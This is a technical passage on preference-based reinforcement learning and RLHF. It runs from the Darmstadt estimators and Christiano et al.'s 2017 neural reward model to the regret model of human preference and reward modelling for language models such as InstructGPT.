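The other estimator comes almost directly from Ng and Russell. Since many rewards can explain the same behaviour, Ng and Russell choose the one that best separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Applied to comparisons, this becomes

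$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(d_i(\theta)\right) \quad\text{subject to } |\theta_j| \le 1 \text{ for every } j, \qquad c(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 2x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm chooses weights that maximize the winners' total lead over the losers. The limits prevent it from increasing that lead merely by scaling up the weights. The function $c$ counts an answer double when the weights violate it. Standard software solves such linear programs exactly and quickly.

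The doubling changes the result for the cleaning robot. Its owner preferred run A (6 square metres, no collisions) to run B (10 square metres, four collisions), and run C (9 square metres, one collision) to run A. Without the doubling, the best solution gives both cleaning and collisions a weight of −1. Run A then beats B by 8 points, which outweighs C's wrong 4-point loss to A. With the doubling, that loss counts as 8 points and cancels the gain. The best weights are now ⅓ per square metre and −1 per collision, which put A 2⅔ points ahead of B and leave C level with A. The ranking SVM put both winners ahead by one point, but the linear program has no minimum margin, so it allows a tie.

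Sometimes the doubling isn't enough. If run B had covered 13 square metres, any collision penalty between 1.75 and 3 square metres would be consistent with both answers. The linear program would still return to weights of −1 and −1 and violate the second answer, because the larger gap between A and B would outweigh the violation. The Bayesian likelihood prevents a larger gap in one comparison from making up for a violation in another. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that the linear program only approximates the 0–1 loss.

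The two estimators also treat poorly determined weights differently. With 700 weights and 41 answers, the linear program always has an optimal solution in which at least 659 weights are exactly −1 or 1. The average of the Bayesian samples stays near zero for any feature that hardly differed between the compared trajectories.

### Improving the policy from recorded transitions

Once the algorithm has a utility for each state, it has to find out which actions lead to high utility later on. The Q-function gives this information. $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total utility the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy from then on. It satisfies

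$$Q(s,a) = U(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s', a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy chooses there.

The Darmstadt algorithm uses a record of every transition the agent has experienced in place of the next-state probabilities that a model would supply. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. For each one, the algorithm computes $U(s)$ with the latest weights and draws an action $a'$ from the current policy. It then represents $Q$ as another weighted sum of features and solves a set of linear equations to make the two sides of the equation for $Q$ agree as closely as possible across the record. This procedure is called least-squares temporal difference learning.

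A new answer from the expert may change the utility of every state, but it doesn't change where the agent's actions led. The algorithm can keep all its old transitions and recompute only their utilities. According to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, most other model-free methods couldn't reuse their data this way and needed many more trials.

It would be risky to switch at once to the action with the highest Q-value in every state, since both the Q-function and the utility are estimates. Wirth and colleagues therefore limit how far the policy may move in one round, measured by KL divergence. If $q(s,a)$ is the current distribution of states and actions, the algorithm looks for a new distribution $p(s,a)$ that solves

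$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_p\left[Q(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) \le \varepsilon.$$

Another constraint keeps the average state features the same as in the recorded data. Without it, the algorithm could raise the expected Q-value simply by assuming that the agent will find itself in better states. The solution is

$$p(s,a) \;\propto\; q(s,a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right),$$

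where $V(s)$ is a baseline for the state. Actions above the baseline become more likely and actions below it less likely. The number $\eta$ depends on $\varepsilon$, and a tighter limit gives a larger $\eta$ and a smaller change.

Suppose a state has two equally likely actions, and one has a higher Q-value. A KL divergence limit of 0.11 lets the algorithm raise that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, and a limit of 0.3 lets it go to 0.87. With no limit, the probability would become 1 and the agent would never try the other action again. RLHF uses a similar limit.

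The formula gives new probabilities only for the states and actions in the record. To extend them to other states, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the recorded actions, weighting each one by $\exp((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\eta)$. For any state, the Gaussian process returns a normal distribution over actions, centred near the heavily weighted actions from similar states. A Gaussian process has no fixed number of parameters, so the designer doesn't have to choose the policy's form in advance.

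The agent then runs the new policy ten times. The algorithm picks the trajectory with the highest utility, and the expert compares it with the best one so far. This selection rule is much simpler than INRIA's expected utility of selection. Variety among the trajectories has to come from the policy's own randomness, which the KL limit keeps from shrinking quickly.

### Tests on four tasks

Wirth and colleagues used only synthetic feedback. A program added up the true rewards of two runs and preferred the run with the higher total. It made two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round. In the first round, the algorithm had no utility function yet and chose the runs at random. The results are medians over 20 repetitions, or 10 for the acrobot.

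| Task | Features | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: reach the best of 25 cells | 25 | About 25 | Linear program ahead of the Bayesian estimators and of INRIA's 2014 method |
| Bicycle: stay upright | 400 | 25 | Linear program and Bayesian average nearly equal and best |
| Swing-up: raise a pendulum and hold it | 700 | 40 | Linear program improved fastest at first; most likely Bayesian sample did best later |
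| Acrobot: swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line | 300 | 15 | Linear program −211.3; earlier method −385.2 |

The acrobot has a motor only at the joint between its two parts, so it has to build up momentum. It loses one point per time step until it reaches the line, so the scores correspond to roughly 211 and 385 steps. Wirth and Fürnkranz's earlier method, published in 2013, learned a preference relation model for actions instead of a utility function. The gain is large, but in discussing later acrobot tests, Wirth attributes part of the improvement over the 2013 method to the Gaussian process policy rather than to the utility function.

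The acrobot test also left out part of the difficulty. A random policy seldom gets the tip over the line within 500 steps, and two failed runs have the same score, so neither is preferred. Wirth and colleagues therefore made sure that every repetition produced a usable comparison within the first three rounds, a guarantee that a person training a real machine would not have.

In the grid world, the cell in one corner is worth 1 point per time step, and the value halves with each move away from it, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner. Most cells have similar values, so they are hard to tell apart by comparing whole runs. Akrour and colleagues needed about 30 comparisons here, and the Darmstadt method learned faster. Based on this result, Wirth and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may not need elaborate ways of directing the agent's exploration if it can control how random the policy is.

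That conclusion rests on a comparison in which the two methods had different amounts of data. Ten runs of 300 steps give 3,000 transitions, so after one round the Darmstadt agent already had three times as many as INRIA used to estimate its model. The Darmstadt agent asked fewer questions but made many more moves. This trade-off works well when runs are easy to repeat and a person's time is scarce, but less well for a robot that wears out. The bicycle results don't resolve the question because the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Wirth and colleagues used a different kind of policy from INRIA's and had no simulator for planning.

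It is also unclear whether the method discounts later states. The formula in the 2016 paper discounts features, and Wirth and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.98. At that rate, a state 50 steps into a run counts for 36% as much as one at the start, and a state 300 steps in counts for 0.2%. The program that gave the answers didn't discount, so it could prefer a run for a late success that barely affected the utility. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues write that all such methods, including this one, score trajectories without discounting, which contradicts the 2016 formula.

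### When was the simple estimator good enough?

The linear program took less than 0.1 seconds, while the sampler took 80 to 90 seconds in the grid world and 100 to 150 seconds on the other tasks where Wirth and colleagues used it. The difference mattered less in practice because fitting the Gaussian process took most of the computing time. In the thesis, Wirth reports that a complete round of the revised method lasted between one and 30 minutes.

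Wirth and colleagues attribute the linear program's success in the grid world to its precision. It solves an approximate problem exactly, while the sampler works on a better problem but only approximates the solution. In the swing-up task, all the estimators had trouble getting past a score of about −1,900. The linear program reached that score first, but the most likely Bayesian sample overtook it in the later rounds, and the Bayesian average did worse than both. On the bicycle, the Bayesian average was slightly ahead of the linear program, so neither way of using the posterior was consistently better.

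The Bayesian estimator's advantages mattered little in these tests. A posterior helps when some answers are wrong, but the program that gave the answers never made a mistake. The posterior also indicates which parts of the utility are still uncertain, but the 2016 algorithm reduced it to a single weight vector and discarded that information. The results therefore support the linear program for consistent answers, but they don't establish how well it would work if a person made mistakes.

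Wirth kept the Bayesian estimator for the thesis and put the uncertainty to use. The revised utility adds a bonus for states whose value is uncertain:

$$U(s) = \bar\theta^\top\phi(s) + k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left((\theta - \bar\theta)^\top\phi(s)\right)^2\right]},$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average weight vector and $k$ sets the size of the bonus. The square root is the standard deviation of the state's utility under the posterior. In the grid world, the bonus sped up learning and made it less likely that the agent would settle on a second-rate policy. In the swing-up task it made little difference.

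A new answer can change the utility so that an older policy scores higher than the current one. The revised algorithm therefore also rescores all the earlier policies and starts the next improvement from the best. In the grid world, it went back 2.6 policies on average with a KL limit of 0.1 and 4.4 with a limit of 0.5. Wirth found that a limit of about 0.3 worked well there, but in the swing-up task, results began to worsen as the limit approached 0.4.

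The thesis also identifies a limitation that a better estimator can't remove, the assumption of a linear utility, which Wirth calls "rather restrictive". Radial basis functions relax this assumption, but a complicated utility needs many of them, and each additional weight may require more comparisons from the expert. Wirth suggests choosing the centres more carefully or replacing the weighted sum with a deep neural network. In either case, a trajectory's score would still have to equal the sum of its steps' scores for ordinary reinforcement learning to use it.

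## How did the 2017 method train a neural reward model?

Wirth suggested replacing the weighted sum with a deep neural network, and Christiano and colleagues did so in the method they published in June 2017. Their network takes in the agent's observation and action at one time step and returns a single number, the predicted reward for that step. In Atari video games the observation is the picture on the screen, so nobody has to choose features. DeepMind (2017) called this reward model the "reward predictor" when it announced the work.

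### Three processes at once

Training consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips, each one to two seconds long.
3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

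In the INRIA and Darmstadt methods, these steps ran one after another, and the agent waited for the expert's answer before it looked for a better policy. The 2017 method runs them in parallel, without any step waiting for another. People took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, so stopping for each of several thousand answers would have added hours to a run.

Because the reward kept changing, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy in small steps toward higher reward. For simulated robots they chose trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Like the Darmstadt update, TRPO limits how far the policy moves in one step, and Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that the two work comparably. This limit may not keep the policy varied enough as the reward changes, so Christiano and colleagues also gave the agent a small bonus for acting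 randomly.

The method collects human comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. After that, the number of comparisons per training step roughly halved each time the length of training doubled. The early comparisons give the agent a usable reward, and the later ones correct the reward model as the agent reaches new situations.

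### Fitting the network to the answers

The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or click "can't tell". To predict the answer, the reward model $\hat r$ scores every step, and a segment $\sigma$ gets the sum of its steps' scores:

$$\hat U(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such sums into $\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)$, the probability that the person prefers the first segment. The sums have no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

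Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)} \left[\mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right].$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the person's answer as (1, 0) if they chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. The program discards pairs of clips that the person couldn't judge.

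Suppose the first segment scores 1 and the second scores 0. The model gives the first a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first segment and 1.31 if they choose the second. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together.

The formula also determines how each comparison affects the scores of individual steps. If the person chose the first clip, adding a small amount to the score of any step in that clip lowers the loss by 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 times that amount, and so does subtracting it from the score of any step in the other clip. Training therefore pushes up the score of every step in the winning clip equally, even if the step had nothing to do with the person's choice. Over many comparisons, a pose that appears equally often in winning and losing clips is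 pushed up about as much as down, while a pose that appears mostly in winning clips ends up with a high score.

A large network can also fit the answers by memorising them. For the robots, the reward model had two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it passed the last four frames, at 84 by 84 pixels, through four convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and then a layer of 64 units. The Atari network had more than 60,000 weights to learn from a few thousand answers. To guard against memorising, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers as a check. They penalised the squared size of the weights, much as the ranking SVM does, and adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. A higher ratio suggests memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is stopping the network from learning. On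 the Atari games they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The full method also averaged several separately trained networks and allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random.

Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't affect the predictions, because two segments of equal length gain the same amount. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also doesn't change the agent's best policy. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the scores to an average of zero and gave them a fixed spread before passing them to the agent. This let them keep the settings that had worked for reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards.

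### Results on robots and Atari games

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent and used it to measure how well the agent did. They also had to remove indirect clues. They covered the score displayed in Atari games with a black area. They also removed episode endings triggered by events such as the robot falling over, because the agent could learn something about the task from them.

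On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may guide agents better because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

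These tasks tested whether the method could recover a rule that was already known. The contractors who gave most of the answers followed written criteria. For the one-legged Hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and use its height to break ties. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the true rewards were all quadratic in the robot's measurements and that a simpler reward model would have been enough. A linear utility could have represented these rewards exactly if its features included the squares and products of those measurements. The robot results therefore show that a neural network can learn such a reward, but they don't show that the tasks required a network.

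The Atari games are a better test of the network, because their rewards have no simple formula in terms of pixels. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, each between two clips of 25 time steps, so they saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.5%. With synthetic feedback, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a lot without reaching it. On most games, human feedback worked as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and it often did about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer comparisons.

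In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the game's score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent seldom manages by chance, but people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance.

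In the last experiments, agents learned behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons given in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. These are the paper's only experiments that used the method for its intended purpose, teaching a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

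Feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

### Clips or single frames, comparisons or numbers

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained the agents on synthetic feedback. Changing how the program chose pairs had mixed effects, and the method worked badly when they collected all the answers before training began.

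One test shortened the segments in the robot tasks from 1.5 seconds to a single time step. The agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons and would have needed significantly more to match the original results. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward, so the drop can't be due to people misreading still pictures. A longer segment gives the reward model information about more steps at once, but less information per frame, because one answer has to cover all of them.

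The best clip length also depends on how much time people need. Even a very short clip took them a while to understand, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, so that people didn't spend most of their time working out what they were looking at.

In another test, the program gave the true total reward of each segment, and the network learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a number contains more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes the numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the network to score the better segment higher. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback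 was consistently better.

The method used comparisons mainly because people give more consistent comparisons than ratings. This test shows that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when perfect ratings are available. It did not measure the difference in consistency, because the program's numbers were always exact.

### What the method took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues followed the "same basic approach" as the INRIA papers of 2012 and 2014, but they name several differences besides scale. The INRIA reward was linear in "hand-coded features", while theirs was a neural network that used no such features on Atari. The 2017 raters compared short clips instead of the whole trajectories that INRIA's experts compared. Christiano and colleagues also mention that they needed to run the processes at the same time and combine several networks to handle a non-linear reward and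 deep reinforcement learning.

The 2012 method got its features by clustering, so "hand-coded" isn't quite the right word for them. But someone still had to decide how to describe behaviour before any learning began.

Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as INRIA, but they estimate that this took less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison took less time because the clips were short. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022) also credit clips with reducing the expert's effort, and describe the method as the first to use a deep network for the utility function.

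Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already proposed in 2012, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, that experts should judge short clips instead of whole solutions. Their clips were 10 steps long on most tasks and 300 on the bicycle task, where 300 steps lasted only a few seconds. Christiano and colleagues say that their way of asking questions closely follows this work. But they learned a reward instead of a distribution over policies, and they used answers from people, while Wilson and colleagues tested their method only with answers from a program. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 method, *Learning from human preferences*, also describes it as a scaled-up version of an idea that others had explored.

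### Clips that start in different situations

Wilson and colleagues started both snippets of a pair in the same state, which required a simulator that could start in any state. Most of the European methods also compared trajectories from a single starting state. Any difference between two such trajectories must come from what the agent did or from chance. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume that they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so they cut their clips from whatever the agent was doing. The two clips in a pair therefore usually began in different situations, and an evaluator could prefer one for its situation rather than the agent's actions.

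Suppose that in one clip the cleaning robot starts in the middle of an open floor and cleans two square metres. In the other, it starts wedged between chair legs and works its way out with one light bump. The first clip has the higher summed score, since the robot cleaned more and hit nothing. But an owner might prefer the second, because getting free was the best thing the robot could have done there. The reward model would then have to raise the scores of the steps in the second clip, including the bump.

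Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by instructing raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. On Atari, raters were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. Raters who follow these instructions judge in the way the formula assumes, by adding up the good and bad events in each clip. The results suggest that this worked well enough on most tasks, but no experiment in the paper compared clips from the same starting state with clips from different ones.

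In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge clips by something other than total reward. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car escaping an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

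The researchers propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start. The bracket contains what it collected plus what it could still achieve afterwards. A segment in which every action was the best available has zero regret, even if the agent's situation was bad. In the car example, the drive towards the wall has high regret because its final state is worth little.

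In this model, the probability of preferring a segment is the logistic function of the difference in regret. When two segments start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels out, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains. If both also run to the end of the task, $V^*(s_k)$ is zero because no reward remains to be collected. Only the summed rewards are left, and the regret model becomes the 2017 formula. When chance plays no part, the choice between the two models therefore doesn't matter for whole trajectories from the same starting state, but it does for short clips from different situations.

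Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world where chance played no part. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that fitted people's preferences better. Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data generated by the regret model, a learner can recover a reward with the same best policies as the original. With summed reward, this can fail, for example when the segments are only one step long. But regret is harder to use, because it depends on the best policy, which the learner doesn't yet know. It also assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it. The Atari raters had been told to play each game for five minutes, and may not always have been able to do this.

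If people do judge by regret, the 2017 method learns a quantity called the optimal advantage instead of a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. A segment's regret is the sum, over its steps, of how much worse each action was than the best one available. The 2017 formula also adds up a score for each step, so the network would learn the negative of each step's shortfall, which is the optimal advantage. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and all worse actions have a negative one, so an agent that maximised a perfectly learned advantage would still behave well. Mistaking the advantage for a reward may therefore do little harm when the fit is good, which could be one reason the method worked despite its simple assumption about how people judge.

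Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, in practice, people find it hard to compare two runs if the starting conditions or tasks are very different. One alternative is to have them judge moments within a single run, for instance by marking where the agent gets closer to its goal or further from it.

### How the surveys classify the method

Wirth and colleagues included the 2017 method in their December 2017 survey. Their overview of algorithms lists it as one of eleven entries under "Learning a Utility Function", alongside the methods from INRIA and Darmstadt. The overview also gives each algorithm's requirements, such as a known model of the environment or a policy with a fixed set of parameters, and only the 2017 method and Darmstadt's 2016 method have none listed. Another table compares loss functions, all written in terms of the utility difference. It has one row for the ranking SVM and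 another for the 2017 method, labelled "sigmoid", which is another name for the logistic curve. The table's title restricts it to linear utility functions, although the survey's text correctly describes the 2017 utility as a deep network.

In this classification, the network represents the utility in a new way, but the learning problem stays the same. Wirth and colleagues say the network makes the approach far more scalable but requires many preferences.

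According to the survey, no known algorithm can handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states, yet the 2017 method routinely compared such segments. The survey was submitted in December 2016, before the 2017 paper appeared, and revised in November 2017, so the statement may be left over from the first version. It may instead mean that no algorithm separates the effect of the initial state from the effect of the actions, which was also true of the 2017 method. The survey suggests taking the expected value of the initial state into account and basing the preference on the advantage function, which is essentially what Knox and colleagues' regret model does.

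Kaufmann and colleagues later distinguished RLHF from preference-based reinforcement learning by the feedback each uses. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF can also use corrections, ratings or comments in ordinary language. By this definition, the 2017 method belongs to both. They note that people often associate RLHF with reward models and deep learning, and preference-based reinforcement learning with learning a policy directly, which conflicts with how both Christiano's and Wirth's groups used the latter term.

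Their brief history of comparisons is less accurate. INRIA's 2011 method already fitted a utility function to an expert's rankings, but they cite the paper as early work that used comparisons to learn policies directly, and write that researchers extended comparisons to learning rewards only in 2016 and 2017.

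## What changed when the behaviour being compared was a written answer?

In 2019, OpenAI began applying the 2017 method to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Labellers, the people hired to give feedback, now read pieces of text instead of watching clips.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the first attempt in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. Readers preferred its continuations to those of the original model at least 86% of the time. Its summaries were less successful because it mostly copied whole sentences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues then concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People preferred their smaller model's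 summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

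| Work | Parameters in the reward model | What labellers did | Amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | Picked the best of four texts | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | Picked the better of two summaries | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | Ranked four to nine answers | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |

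### A prompt and an answer in place of a trajectory

Writing an answer fits the usual definitions of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The prompt $x$ is the starting state, and the finished answer $y$ completes the trajectory. For the reward, however, Ouyang and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action. The model receives a random prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

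Labellers always compare answers to the same prompt, so both trajectories start in the same state, and a labeller can no longer prefer one answer because it had the easier question. The 2017 clips usually started in different states. With text, researchers can repeat a starting state just by submitting the same prompt again.

The shared prompt also removes much of the disagreement over whether people judge by summed reward or by regret. The distinction matters only if the starting states differ, the trajectories are incomplete or chance plays a part. Two complete answers to one prompt have the same starting state, and chance plays no part because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. But this holds only if the conversation ends with the answer. If the conversation continues, the user's reply is unpredictable, and an answer that asks a good question may be valuable mainly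 for what the user says next.

Because answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt, the reward model could add five points to every answer to one prompt without changing any of its predictions. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a good answer to a hard question deserves a higher score than a mediocre answer to an easy one. This does little harm in training, since the policy chooses among answers, not among prompts.

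### One score for the whole answer

The 2017 reward model scored every time step and added up the scores. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained a network to give one number, $r(x, y)$, to a finished summary, with no reward along the way. The loss for a comparison between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-)\right)}\right).$$

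This is the 2017 loss with the two sums replaced by two single scores.

In this respect the language models are closer to INRIA's method than to the methods of 2016 and 2017. INRIA's utility $\theta^\top\psi(\tau)$ scored a finished demonstration as a whole, and in the 2011 and 2012 versions the search for better policies used only that total. The Darmstadt and 2017 methods needed a score for each step because their reinforcement learning algorithms used it as a reward.

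Because INRIA's features were shares of time, its score could still be broken down into steps and did not depend on the order of events. The score of a written answer can depend on order. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with summaries in which people's roles were swapped, as if "she lent him money" had become "he lent her money". The larger reward model scored the original summary higher in 97.2% of cases. A score based only on word counts would be very unlikely to achieve this.

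A sum over tokens could also capture order if each token's score depended on all the text before it. But two answers, unlike the 2017 clips, are seldom equally long, so adding a constant to every token's score would favour the longer answer, or the shorter one if the constant were negative. A single score for the whole answer avoids this problem, although the network can still learn a preference for length from the data. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model gave the new version a higher score only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

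Because only the whole answer is scored, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to the TRPO algorithm used in the 2017 robot experiments. PPO trains another network, called a value function, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. Roughly, PPO makes a token more likely if it leads to a better result than the value function predicted. The reward also includes a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started as.

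### Starting from a pretrained language model

The 2017 network began with random weights, so it had to learn both what the pictures showed and what people liked from a few thousand comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the language model, which had already learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text.

GPT-2 represents its input text as a list of 1,280 numbers, and its final layer converts this list into a probability for each possible next token. The researchers replaced that layer with one that outputs a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers as the score. The new layer's weights were random at first, but the rest of the network could already process language. Training on human choices then adjusted the network to predict which text people would prefer. Stiennon's and Ouyang's groups did the same with models that had first learned to imitate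 human-written summaries or answers.

As in the 2017 Atari experiments, nobody had to choose features, but here the network also had a useful representation of text before the first comparison. This may explain why 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models learned to recognise positive and negative text from very few labelled examples. Quadrupling the number of choices to 20,000 brought almost no improvement, and readers were nearly evenly split on which of the two models they preferred.

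Ziegler's group went through the human choices only once in each round of training to keep the network from memorising them. Lambert says a single pass is still the most common practice.

### Rankings split into pairs

A labeller has to read the prompt before judging any answer, and can then judge several answers without reading it again. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed four texts at a time and asked for the best. They modelled the probability of choosing text $b$ as

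$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_1)} + e^{r(x,\,y_2)} + e^{r(x,\,y_3)} + e^{r(x,\,y_4)}}.$$

With only two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. INRIA's first method had also used rankings.

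The number of pairs overstates how much information the labellers provided. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about as much information as 18 independent yes-or-no judgements, half the number of pairs, which is 36. A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If a labeller wrongly puts the best of nine answers last, eight pairs are wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they shuffled all the pairs together. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so the network trained on it repeatedly during a single pass through the data, and it began to memorise. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

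$$\text{loss for one prompt} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln\left(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-)\right)}\right).$$

The network now processes each answer once and uses its score in every pair that contains it, which also saves computation. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

It is also possible to model a ranking without splitting it up. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $y_1$ is the top answer and $y_K$ the bottom one, the probability of the ranking is

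$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \ldots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_j)}}.$$

The first factor is Ziegler's formula for choosing the best text. Lambert gives Starling, an early family of chat models, as an example of this approach, but writes that no change to the usual pairwise loss has become standard.

### Comparisons collected in large batches

INRIA's robot updated its utility function after every comparison, and the 2017 method collected comparisons throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues also collected comparisons throughout training when they taught a model to summarise, retraining the reward model 19 times as the policy improved. They trained a second policy using only comparisons of the original model's summaries. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with ongoing comparisons 71% of the time. On the style tasks, the two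 ways of collecting feedback worked equally well.

Despite this result, Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches. They sent many comparisons to labellers at once, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. They did this to improve the quality of the feedback, because Ziegler's labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor. For the same reason, they worked more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions and regular comments on their work. Afterwards the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

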